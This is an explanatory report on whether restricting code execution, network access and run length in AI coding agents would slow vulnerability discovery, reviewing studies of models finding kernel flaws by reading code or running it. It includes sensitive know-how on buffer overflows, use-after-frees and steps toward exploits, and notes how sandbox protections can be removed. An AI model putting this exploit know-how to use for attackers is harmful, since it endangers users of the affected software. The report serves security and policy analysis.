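# Limiting code execution, network access and autonomy in AI coding products to slow vulnerability discovery

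## How AI coding products work and how software flaws are found

AI coding products are programs in which a large language model reads, writes and repairs software at a user's request. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two of the best known. A model that can repair code can usually also find flaws that an attacker could exploit, and in 2026 the strongest models became very good at finding them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described Anthropic's new general-purpose model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic held the model back from general release and used it to secure important software instead.

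One proposed way to slow vulnerability discovery is to restrict the AI coding product while leaving the model's skills intact. The developer releases the model but limits its ability to run code, access the network, or work unsupervised for long stretches. This report calls such a restriction a tool limit. Judging whether tool limits would slow anyone down requires some knowledge of what a coding product does outside the model and what bug hunters do besides reading code.

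### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. To get a command run, the model outputs a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, points out that without a harness a model can answer questions but cannot reliably run code, open files, remember earlier work or finish a complicated job. A coding agent is a model and a harness working in a loop.

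In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a login module. The harness first assembles a prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the current folder and finally the user's message, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). The tools normally include a shell, a command line through which the model can build, run and inspect programs. The model first requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests and appends the result, three failures, to the prompt. On the second pass the model requests the two relevant files. On the third it edits one of them and requests the tests again, and all three now pass. On the fourth it produces a message with no tool request, and the loop stops.

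Anthropic counts that as four turns, but Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. "Pass" is therefore a less ambiguous word for one trip around the loop.

Each kind of tool limit acts at a specific point in this process. If the harness leaves the shell off the list of tools, or rejects requests for it, the model can still propose a fix but gets no test results back. If the shell is available but the network is not, the tests run, but any command that needs another machine fails. A cap on passes ends the run early. With a cap of two, the agent in Anthropic's example would have stopped before it edited anything.

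### Three ways of shipping a model

AI developers offer the same model in several forms that differ in who runs the commands and who controls network access.

In a chat product, the AI company runs the commands. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude's chat product executes code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Anthropic also builds the network controls, and customers choose among the settings. Anthropic's help pages state that new Enterprise organisations start with outbound network access off, while Team plans start with access only to package managers (the services from which programmers download shared libraries). An organisation's owner can change either default. ChatGPT works similarly. The programmer Simon Willison found that it could run shell commands and code in ten languages besides Python. He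 also found that its container could not make outbound requests directly, but could install packages through a special proxy and download files through a separate tool. A chat product that could not run code or access the network would be more restricted than either company's current product.

A coding agent usually runs commands on the developer's own computer, and the developer decides what those commands can reach. The main protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a command can access. By default, Codex edits only files in the project folder, has no network access, and asks the user before exceeding those limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* documents a one-line setting that turns the network on and a flag, with "dangerously" in its name, that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but it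 is off until the user enables it. Claude Code first relied on permission prompts, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of them. In recent versions, an automatic classifier reviews most actions instead. *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a security firm's study of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor found that protections varied widely by product, operating system and configuration.

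Some coding agents run on the servers of the company that develops them. In the cloud version of Codex, everything runs in OpenAI's containers. Setup scripts have full internet access, but the agent, which starts after they run, has none unless the customer enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*.

Customers use the API, a programming interface, to call a model from their own software. The customer normally writes the harness, runs the commands on machines it chooses and controls their network, so limits in the model developer's products have little effect on API customers. However, Anthropic runs web searches and code on its own servers for customers who turn those tools on, and OpenAI rents out a hosted sandbox whose network access the customer selects.

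### From suspicion to exploit

Security researchers find flaws in many ways, but most of the work falls into four steps: choosing where to look, forming a candidate finding, confirming it, and building an exploit. Suppose a photo organiser, written in the programming language C, has three hundred source files. Nobody reads that many files with equal care, so the first step is to choose where to look. Most of the files draw menus or handle printing, but a handful read picture files, which arrive by email and download from strangers. A sensible researcher starts with that handful, because whoever sends a picture controls every byte that this code processes.

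In one of the picture-reading files are these lines:

```c
char caption[64];
int len = read_u16(file);
read_bytes(file, caption, len);
```

The first line reserves 64 bytes of memory for a caption. The second reads a number from the picture file, which is supposed to be the caption's length and can be anything up to 65,535. The third copies that many bytes into the reserved space. None of these lines checks whether the length is more than 64. If the number in the file were 200, the third line would write 136 bytes past the end of the space, into memory that holds something else, an error called a buffer overflow.

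So far it is a candidate finding, a suspected flaw that nobody has shown to be real. An earlier function may reject every picture with a long caption, or the program may no longer call this code. To find out, the bug hunter compiles the program with a checker that halts it on any write outside the memory reserved for that write, then makes a picture with a 200-byte caption and opens it. If the program halts at the third line, the flaw is real. If it shows an ordinary error message instead, the flaw is probably not real. Careful reasoning about every route through the program can sometimes settle the question, but it takes longer and is easier to get wrong.

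A confirmed overflow in a photo organiser is so far only a way to crash the program. To make an exploit, an attacker has to turn the crash into something useful, such as control of the machine. The overwritten bytes may include the return address, which determines where the program jumps when the current function ends, and an attacker who controls that value may control what the program does next. To make this harder, modern systems place a secret guard value in front of the return address and stop the program if the guard value changes. They also shuffle the layout of memory at every start and refuse to execute memory meant for data. Getting past these defences often takes many trial runs and a second flaw that reveals where things are in memory.

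Anthropic's researchers draw a similar distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join them into complete attack chains.

The first two steps of the example need only static reading, or looking for flaws in code without running it. The last two rely on dynamic testing, which means running the program and watching what it does. This division is not strict. Some bug hunters use fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of slightly damaged files until it crashes, which gives them the suspicion of a flaw and much of the proof at once.

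Defenders and attackers also stop at different places. The maintainer of the photo organiser can stop after confirmation and write a fix, whereas an attacker who wants control of the machine needs the exploit. Even for defenders, sorting real flaws from suspicions is a large job. By May 2026, according to Aspen Digital, the partners in Anthropic's defensive programme had sifted about 23,000 possible flaws in open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 of high or critical severity. (The two figures do not give a false-alarm rate, because the larger one includes minor flaws.)

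### Why developers cannot easily remove the skill

The fix for the photo organiser is one line that rejects any caption longer than 64 bytes, but knowing that the line is needed requires knowing about the flaw. A programmer debugging a crash works backwards from the overwritten memory to the unchecked length. A reviewer reading the code before it enters the product checks whether anything stops the length from being too large, and so does a bug hunter. A model trained to overlook the problem would presumably write it into new code and approve it in other people's.

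The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview's security skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, with no training on security tasks. Developers are still trying to separate security skill from general coding skill. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Opus 4.7 is weaker at security than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable across the board, so the difference is little evidence that the experiment worked. Such training looks least promising for spotting missing checks and most promising for exploit building, since few ordinary programmers ever need to defeat a shuffled memory layout.

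### The proposal

A tool limit is a rule in a product that denies the model code execution, network access or long unsupervised runs, and that the user cannot override. Users can generally relax the sandboxes and permission prompts in today's coding agents, which mainly protect them from their own agent if it makes a mistake or follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page.

The proposal would restrict what AI coding products can do for customers in order to slow vulnerability discovery, which is an unusual use of such restrictions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards they call for, lists restricted permissions among the protections against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own initiative. Against malicious users, it lists refusals, monitoring and control over who gets access. OpenAI's *Responding to the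 next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) later announced isolated test environments and restricted network and tool access for the company's internal work on its strongest models.

Tool limits are meant to preserve the model's skill at spotting flaws while withholding the means to test them automatically. An ordinary developer still has a model that notices the unchecked caption and suggests the missing line of code. A would-be attacker gets the same observation, but the product won't test a thousand such suspicions overnight and build on the ones that hold up. The attacker can still copy the model's suggestions into a terminal and run them by hand. The case for tool limits therefore depends on how much that manual work slows an attacker down, and on how much of the danger comes from steps that don't require running code.

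OpenAI's own description of its most dangerous model gives the idea some support. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, with added safeguards against misuse. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems and with no human involvement.
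- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets.

OpenAI's plain-language summary says that Astra can do the first of these "with the right tools and access", and its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, repeats the phrase. The 2025 framework had already included this condition in its definition, which referred to "a tool-augmented model". The Critical rating therefore describes the model with its tools, and the model could still be harmful without them. OpenAI's announcement gave no results for Astra without its tools, and the published exploit scores came from a version with fuller cyber access than ordinary customers get. Testing is needed to establish how much of the ability remains without the tools.

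That measurement is easier to discuss using four configurations, ordered from most to least restricted. The second involves a repository, which is a project's full collection of source files.

| Configuration | What the model can do | Closest current setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Read what the user pastes in and answer in text | A chat product with code execution switched off |
| Reading agent | Open and search every file in a repository, but run nothing | Codex in read-only mode, with no option to approve more |
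| Sandboxed agent | Edit files, and build and run programs through a shell, with no network | Codex with its default settings |
| Full agent | All of the above, with network access | Codex with the sandbox removed |

Codex users can currently move down this table by changing a setting, which a tool limit would remove. The length of an unsupervised run varies separately and matters most for the three agents. A sandboxed agent, for example, might stop for a human after ten passes or run all night. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets the operator cap the number of passes or the money spent. If the operator sets neither cap, the loop runs until the model finishes.

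## Finding flaws by reading code alone

Models have found serious, unreported flaws in operating-system kernels by reading code alone, which is all that the chat-only and reading-agent configurations allow. They are much worse at telling real flaws from imagined ones this way. How well they do so depends on how much code they see at once and what the tester has told them to look for, which explains much of why published results seem to contradict each other.

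### Following data and memory through the text

A reader can spot the caption bug in the photo organiser by following one number through the code. Finding another large family of flaws requires following the lifetime of an object. A program requests a piece of memory from the system, uses it and then frees it, after which the system may reassign the same memory to another part of the program. If some code has kept the old address and uses it, it reads or overwrites whatever is there now. Programmers call this a use-after-free, and an attacker who controls the new contents can sometimes take over the machine. To find one by reading, a reviewer has to track every pointer to the object, the line that frees it, and any later line that can still reach it.

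A model that reads code without running it has to work out what the code would do. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, describes giving more than 25 models a small exercise of this kind. A Java program puts a constant, the user's input and a second constant into a list, removes the first item, and then uses the item at position 1 in a database query. Java counts from zero, so position 1 now holds the second constant and the user's input never reaches the query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that position 1 held the user's input and reported a flaw that wasn't there, while some much smaller models got it right.

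Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how often this simulated execution goes wrong. They asked deepseek-chat, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to predict the output of 135 small Python programs step by step, and checked 1,257 claims in its reasoning. The model made no errors in the 337 static claims, which can be determined from the program's control and data flow without running it. The other 920 claims were about a particular run, such as how many times a loop repeats or what value a variable holds. The model got 3.0% of 234 such claims wrong on one set of programs and 0.4% of 686 on the other. These errors, about ten in all, were typically miscounted lengths or loops.

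Those rates come from one model tested on programs far smaller than a kernel. The programs were in Python, which manages memory automatically, so the test contained no use-after-frees. Small error rates also compound. If each claim about a specific run had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a chain of fifty such claims would be entirely right only about 22% of the time.

In real audits, overlooking or misjudging relevant facts seems to be a bigger problem than misreading code. Liu and Gao also gave the model 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired twin. It judged both versions correctly in only 10 pairs, even though its statements about individual lines were almost always true. Its errors came from leaving out the operation that mattered or weighing the facts badly.

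Liu and Gao's main experiment, which tested eleven model configurations, helps explain the omissions. They attached invented notes to functions. When a note falsely stated that a safety check existed, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. When a note falsely stated that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models usually searched for the check and found it. The false reassurances did not prompt this search. However, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of them when asked in a separate call to test each claim against the code, so a second reading can correct much of this weakness without executing the code.

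### o3 and the Linux file server

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes an early demonstration of how well a model could find flaws by reading code alone. In May 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan was auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had found a use-after-free by hand, which became CVE-2025-37778 (CVE numbers identify entries in the public catalogue of known flaws), and he used it to test o3, then OpenAI's new reasoning model. He called o3 through the API with no tools and no agent loop, and pasted in the code with a description of ksmbd and of what an attacker could control. He told the model to look for use-after-frees and to prefer reporting nothing over reporting something false.

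The first version of the test contained about 3,300 lines of code: the handler for one kind of request, the functions it calls, up to three levels deep, and the code that sets up and closes connections. In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and raised 28 false alarms. (The published figures add up to 102.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw 3 times in 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

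Heelan then supplied the code for every kind of request at once, about 12,000 lines. The hit rate for the known flaw dropped to 1 in 100. Among the other reports, however, was a flaw that he hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user off. The file-sharing protocol lets two network connections belong to the same login session, and the trouble comes from the order in which they act:

| Order | First connection | Second connection, same session |
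|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Starts work on a request, such as writing a file |
| 2 | Receives a logoff and waits for its own requests to finish | Still working |
| 3 | Frees the record of the logged-in user | Still working |
| 4 | | Reads the user record, whose memory is now free |

This became CVE-2025-37899, and every part of it is visible in the source code. The logoff code waits only for requests on its own connection before it frees the user record. ksmbd counts the requests using a session, but not those using the user record inside it. A tester running the program would notice the flaw only if a request arrived within a short window, so reading the code may be the easier way to find it.

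Heelan had proposed repairing the first flaw by clearing the pointer straight after freeing the record. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because a second connection could use the record between the two steps. Heelan had missed this problem, but when he went back through o3's earlier reports, he found it in some of them.

Heelan did much of the work himself. He picked the subsystem, decided which code to include, named the type of flaw, and read the reports. He estimated that the larger test produced about fifty bad reports for every good one. Replying to a reader, he argued that this hardly matters to someone who has a way to check results, because they can discard the bad ones even if 99% are nonsense. A product with limited tools does not provide that kind of automatic checking.

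### AISLE's two tests

Heelan's model was out of date by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One of the findings Anthropic highlighted was CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw in the open-source operating system FreeBSD that closely resembles the caption bug. A function that handles login credentials for network file sharing reserves 128 bytes, fills 32 of them with a header, and then copies in a credential whose length comes from the network. The function doesn't check that the credential fits into the remaining 96 bytes. Credentials can be up to 400 bytes long, so an attacker can write 304 bytes too many.

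AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes such flaws. Within two days of the announcement, Fort cut out the vulnerable function and gave it to eight smaller models, each in a single call without tools. He told them that the function handled credentials from the network and the length came from the incoming packet. All eight found the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, is an open-weight model that activates 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

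The models did much worse on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system related to FreeBSD. Network packets carry sequence numbers that restart from zero after reaching their maximum, and OpenBSD compares them in a way that fails when two numbers are about half the range apart. A carefully chosen number can therefore pass two checks that should be mutually exclusive. The code then empties a list and writes through a null pointer, which crashes the machine. One of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, identified this whole sequence. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

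After a reader asked about the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort tested each model on it three times. Of the six models in his published table, only GPT-OSS-120b correctly found the repaired code safe every time. Three models never did. They reported that a negative length could pass the new check, but the length is an unsigned number and can't be negative. A model that reports an overflow whether or not one exists is of little use, so the perfect score on the vulnerable version overstates what most of these models could do.

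Giving a model the right function also skips the first step of bug hunting. Fort's follow-up, described in *System Over Model*, addressed that objection by scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel, roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. For the scan, AISLE built nano-analyzer, a single Python program of about 1,700 lines that processed each file in three stages.

1. A cheap model wrote a briefing on the file, covering what it does, where outside data enters and which memory buffers have a fixed size.
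2. A second call looked for flaws with the briefing in hand, guided by worked examples of common memory errors.
3. Further calls reviewed each finding several times with a sceptical prompt, and a final call decided whether to keep it.

Every stage used GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range. Its only tool was text search across the source files. It could not run code or choose which file to open next. The scan took ten hours, and the API bill for the whole weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs, was less than $100.

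Hundreds of findings survived the third stage. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, using coding assistants, and reported several to FreeBSD. Fort lists two bugs in one networking subsystem as confirmed, but he also says the maintainer, Rick Macklem, had confirmed only the first, a missing fix from 2017. Another report concerned a memory corruption bug that had been in the networking code for about 26 years. AISLE built a reproducer for it, an input that triggers the error while a memory checker is running, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity.

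So the scan produced its candidates by reading, but AISLE did not confirm them by reading alone. The experiment is good evidence that a text-only scan can cheaply reduce a kernel to a list short enough for a person to go through. It is much weaker evidence that the list would be worth much to someone with no means of testing it. (FreeBSD patched three more AISLE finds on 29 April, but Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, attributes those to the company's full AI system.)

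An outside rerun gives a better idea of how noisy nano-analyzer's results are. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both first runs missed CVE-2026-4747. One of the models, Gemma 4 31B, had invented a length check that isn't in the code. Gemma found the overflow in all seventeen further scans of the same file, so the miss was bad luck. False alarms were a more persistent problem. Gemma's first run had marked 30 findings as valid, but clearbluejar checked them all against the source and found only one real defect, which was unrelated to CVE-2026-4747.

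clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model traced each finding back to a point where an attacker could supply data, again with nothing but text search. That cut the 30 findings to 5. Given the CVE-2026-4747 finding separately, the new stage kept it in five runs out of five. A fair amount of the sorting that people do by running code is therefore possible by reading more carefully, although the survivors still needed a check by hand.

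### Why Semgrep got a different answer

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, published its replication, *Needles and haystacks* (2026), on 17 April. Its main conclusion was the opposite, that no model found the two Mythos flaws without extremely revealing hints. Semgrep tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, eight times each, first on the whole file and then on the single vulnerable function. The prompt simply asked the model to find the vulnerability.

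When given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs for FreeBSD and 1 of 40 for OpenBSD. When given only one function, Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 of their runs. For OpenBSD, Opus found at least two of the flaw's three parts in every run and all three in one, while Gemini missed the flaw in all eight runs.

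| Test of CVE-2026-4747 | What the model received | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, isolated code | One function, and a note that the length comes from the network | Reporting the overflow | 8 of 8 models |
| AISLE, nano-analyzer | Whole file, a briefing, worked examples, repeated review | The overflow survives the review | 13 of 18 runs |
| Semgrep, whole file | Whole file, plain request | Right function as the main finding | 2 of 40 runs |
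| Semgrep, single function | One function, plain request | Right function as the main finding | 24 of 24 runs for the three models named above |

On this reading, the two firms agree about the FreeBSD function on its own. Semgrep's top grade required the model to give the size of the overflow or name the limit the code failed to enforce. No run did either, so Semgrep reported that none found the flaw. AISLE asked only whether the model had found the overflow.

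The whole-file results differ for more substantial reasons. Semgrep asked for one vulnerability and graded only the first answer, so a run that mentioned the right function later did not count. If any mention counted, the FreeBSD score would rise from 2 to 10 runs in 40, and the OpenBSD score from 1 to 11. A scanner that produces a list does not need to put the best finding first. Nano-analyzer also used narrower prompts, which concentrated on memory errors in C, and it prompted the model several times. clearbluejar's reruns with the same pipeline suggest that AISLE's better score owes more to these design choices than to luck.

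Semgrep's complaint about hints is strongest for the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE's prompt told the models to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around, which is most of what they needed to work out. But hints vary in how much they reveal. For a few dollars, a scanner can prompt a model to check every file in a kernel for problems with wraparound or with lengths that come from outside, but it can't include a hint that fits only one function and was written by someone who already knew the flaw. AISLE's nano-analyzer results did not include the OpenBSD flaw, and Fort concedes that the tool would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

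AISLE and Semgrep each reached a conclusion that suits its own product. AISLE argues that the system around the model matters more than the model, and it sells such a system. Semgrep found that models do better when conventional analysis first selects the parts of the code to examine, which is how its product works. Both published enough detail for others to check, and the disagreement is much smaller once the scoring is clear.

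### Results from newer models

Results from the second half of 2026 also vary. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 64 pairs of functions, each pair made up of a function with a use-after-free flaw and its repaired version. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 judged 59% or 60% of the functions correctly, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B judged 46% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol called both versions vulnerable in a third of the pairs, and it named the right type of flaw in only 13% of the vulnerable functions. About 60% of the correct verdicts came with reasoning that was made up or impossible to verify.

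That looks far worse than Heelan's result with a much older model, but the tasks differ. Hu and colleagues supplied a small slice of code, and whether a use-after-free is possible often depends on functions outside the slice. In 19% to 34% of answers, the models relied on guesses about code they hadn't seen. A chat user who pastes in one function puts the model in the same position. A reading agent could open the other functions, but this seems to help mainly with rejecting false alarms. *Wake 5* (2026) reports a test on 55 known bugs and 79 non-bugs in blockchain software, in which some agents had extra tools that looked up definitions and callers but didn't run the program. These agents were better at dismissing the non-bugs but did not find more of the bugs.

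In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), security staff at Airbnb tested agents on flaws that outside researchers, hired testers or the company's own engineers had already found in its code. They gave each agent the repository as it stood just before a repair, without saying what the flaw was. The best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 69% of 49 flaws, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. When the agents instead reviewed the change that had introduced a flaw, GPT-5.5 did best, finding 57% after a round of prompt tuning. A second model judged whether each finding would have led to the repair, so its mistakes affect these rates. The rates also don't measure how many false alarms the agents raised.

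A larger benchmark, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026), measured how many access-control flaws models found in four codebases and how many of their reports were real. It tested one type of flaw, in which a user can get someone else's record by changing an identifier in a request, such as an invoice number, because the code never checks who owns the record. Reviewers had confirmed 144 real cases. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of them, the best result for a model without a specialised harness, and 76.5% of its reports were real. GPT-5.6 Terra found 29.4%, with 83.3% of its reports real, at $2.84 per run. The weakest model found 6.7%.

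Mythos found only 13.9% of the flaws in Semgrep's test, but Semgrep could access it only through Anthropic's security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once. Semgrep also graded Mythos by a different method. Results generally depended heavily on the harness. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best harness as in its worst.

The share of findings that are real looks far higher than it did in 2025. DZone describes an earlier test on eleven Python web applications in which 14% of Claude Code's findings and 18% of Codex's were real. The two tests used different code and rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the direction fits what else is known about these models. The newer results all come from models less capable than GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what models can now find by reading code alone.

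Models that look for flaws by reading code still give inconsistent results from run to run. Snyk (2026), another seller of security tools, ran Claude over the same code five times with the same prompt and harness. Findings that matched those of Snyk's own scanner were stable. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. A single run that reports no flaws is therefore poor evidence that the code is safe.

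### What reading finds and what it misses

Reading works best when the source of untrusted input and the dangerous operation are close together in the code and the flaw is a missing check between them. CVE-2026-4747 is a clear example. Reading also works well for errors that cause no crash. Models can draw on extensive information about network protocols and common software libraries to identify functions that break a published standard, misuse a library or contradict their own comments. Fuzzing rarely detects these errors because the program keeps running normally.

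The best record of this comes from the file-transfer program curl. ZeroPath (2025) reports that its AI-based source analyser found 170 verified issues in curl, ranging from common C mistakes to logic errors and departures from protocol standards. The trade journal Elektroniktidningen spoke to curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, about an earlier batch of 50, which conventional analysers had overlooked for years. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that scans by several AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for security flaws with CVE numbers. Even when a list of bugs is accurate, most of them are of no use to an attacker.

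Flaws that depend on the order of events are harder to find, despite Heelan's success. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Codex and Claude Code, given an entire repository to read freely, tended to declare vulnerable code safe. They did worst on memory errors where safety depends on that order. Models shown a single suspicious function tend to make the opposite mistake and flag too much code as vulnerable. This is most likely because a question about one function already directs the model to the right place, while a model given a repository has to find that place itself.

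A model that looks for flaws by reading code misses many of them because it never examines the code that contains them. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* reports that a model may overlook up to 90% of a web application's entry points. A harness can list the entry points with ordinary program analysis and feed them to the model one by one without running the application, so withholding the shell does little to protect code that the model skipped on its first pass. Lists of the flaws a model found also don't show how many it missed. Nobody knows, for example, how many flaws remain in the FreeBSD kernel after the AISLE scan. For this reason, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, rates systems by the share of their findings that turn out to be real.

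Models that only read code also struggle with subtle arithmetic, as the OpenBSD flaw showed, and with facts that don't appear in the code under review. After his isolated-code test, Fort asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD overflow. He first told them that the compiler had left this buffer without a guard value and that the kernel did not shuffle its memory layout. Given those facts, the models he graded all proposed a sensible general technique. He then told them that the attack needed more than 1,000 bytes but the overflow offered only 304. Mythos had solved this by spreading the attack over 15 separate requests. None of the smaller models proposed that, though several suggested shorter attacks or ways of fetching the rest from elsewhere in memory. Fort did not run any of their suggestions, and he noted that the most promising one might fail in its details.

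## What running the code adds

When a model can only read code, people have to check which of the flaws it reports are real, as they did with AISLE's nano-analyzer. A model with a shell can check them itself. When a test fails, it can also look for the reason and try again, which experiments suggest matters most for flaws that are hard to trigger.

### What a shell gives a bug hunter

With a shell, a coding agent can test the caption flaw in the photo organiser by itself. It can compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that halt the program at a memory error. AddressSanitizer catches use-after-frees and reads and writes outside the memory reserved for them. MemorySanitizer catches the use of memory that the program never filled in, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches errors such as arithmetic overflow. Without these checks, a 200-byte caption might overwrite bytes that the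 program never uses again, and the picture would open as usual, with no sign of the error. AddressSanitizer also prints the line at fault and the chain of function calls that led there.

If the program doesn't halt, either the flaw isn't real or the input never reached it. To help tell which, the agent can use a debugger to pause the program at a chosen line and see each variable's value, or a coverage report to see which parts of the program ran. If the program rejected the file straight away because of a wrong checksum, for example, the agent corrects the checksum and tries again.

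A shell also lets the model run a fuzzer. Modern fuzzers keep any damaged file that reaches new code and damage it further, so they reach deeper into a program over many runs. They struggle when a file must contain a correct checksum or one particular value, which a model can often supply after reading the code. Each run also takes many hours of preparation, according to CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national incident-response team. Somebody has to read the documentation, write a short program that feeds random data to the target's functions, configure the memory checks, and analyse any crashes. The team is building a system in which a language model does this work.

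### Getting an input to reach the flaw

Finding an input that triggers a flaw can be harder than spotting the flaw. The input has to pass every check on the way to the faulty line, and the program has to be in the right state when execution reaches that line. *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation* (2026) points out that some of the conditions, such as a particular arrangement of memory, don't appear in the nearby source code. Human experts read the code, guess what would trigger the flaw, write a test input, use a debugger to see why it failed, and try again. *PBFuzz* (2025) describes an agent that imitates this loop.

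In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026) describe PAGENT, an agent they built solely to produce an input that crashes a program, given its source code and the location of a flaw. One flaw was in GNU Binutils, a set of tools for inspecting compiled programs, in the decoder for a chip called the TIC30. The agent's inputs went to the decoder for a different chip, the TIC4X, and nothing crashed. The coverage report showed that the TIC30 code had not run, so the agent changed the value that selects the chip and triggered the flaw. In another case, the report showed that only 10% of a function had run. The agent concluded that the program had stopped processing the file early, and traced the problem to a zero it had placed at byte 544.

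Desai and colleagues tested PAGENT on 203 known flaws in ten projects, with and without two kinds of help. Static help is a description of the flaw from conventional analysis software, including the chain of function calls that leads to it. Dynamic help is feedback from each run. Using the model DeepSeek 3.2, PAGENT triggered 130 of the flaws with both kinds of help and about 42% fewer without dynamic help. With the weaker DeepSeek 3.1, removing dynamic help reduced the number triggered by about 25%. Dynamic help alone worked about as well as static help alone.

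These figures probably understate the effect of removing the shell. PAGENT's workspace includes a shell and Python, and the static-only variant seems to have kept both while losing the coverage and timing reports. The static analysis runs on a compiled version of the project, so removing the shell from a product would also remove some of the static help, unless the developer built the analysis in.

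*Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using software at the core of mobile phone networks. An agent that could run its inputs and revise them triggered 19 of 22 known flaws, while prompting the model directly, with no feedback, triggered 8. Someone with only a chat window could therefore have obtained a working input for about a third of these flaws. Running the code also introduced a source of error, because an input could crash the program at a different flaw before it reached the suspected one. Twelve false alarms survived the tests for this reason.

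### Naptime and Firefox

Two well-known successes are often cited as evidence for giving models tools, but in both of them other things changed as well.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, described Naptime, a system that gave a model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger, and target programs compiled with AddressSanitizer. They tested it on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's benchmark of small artificial programs. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on more advanced memory errors.

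Meta's original prompt had shown the model the whole program and demanded a single string that would break it, with no reasoning allowed. Naptime let the model reason, gave it up to 16 steps per attempt, and counted a success if any of up to 20 attempts worked. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's prompt with repeated attempts, which makes a fairer comparison possible. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, with AddressSanitizer switched on for both memory-error tests:

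| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory errors | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory errors, with an unintended shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

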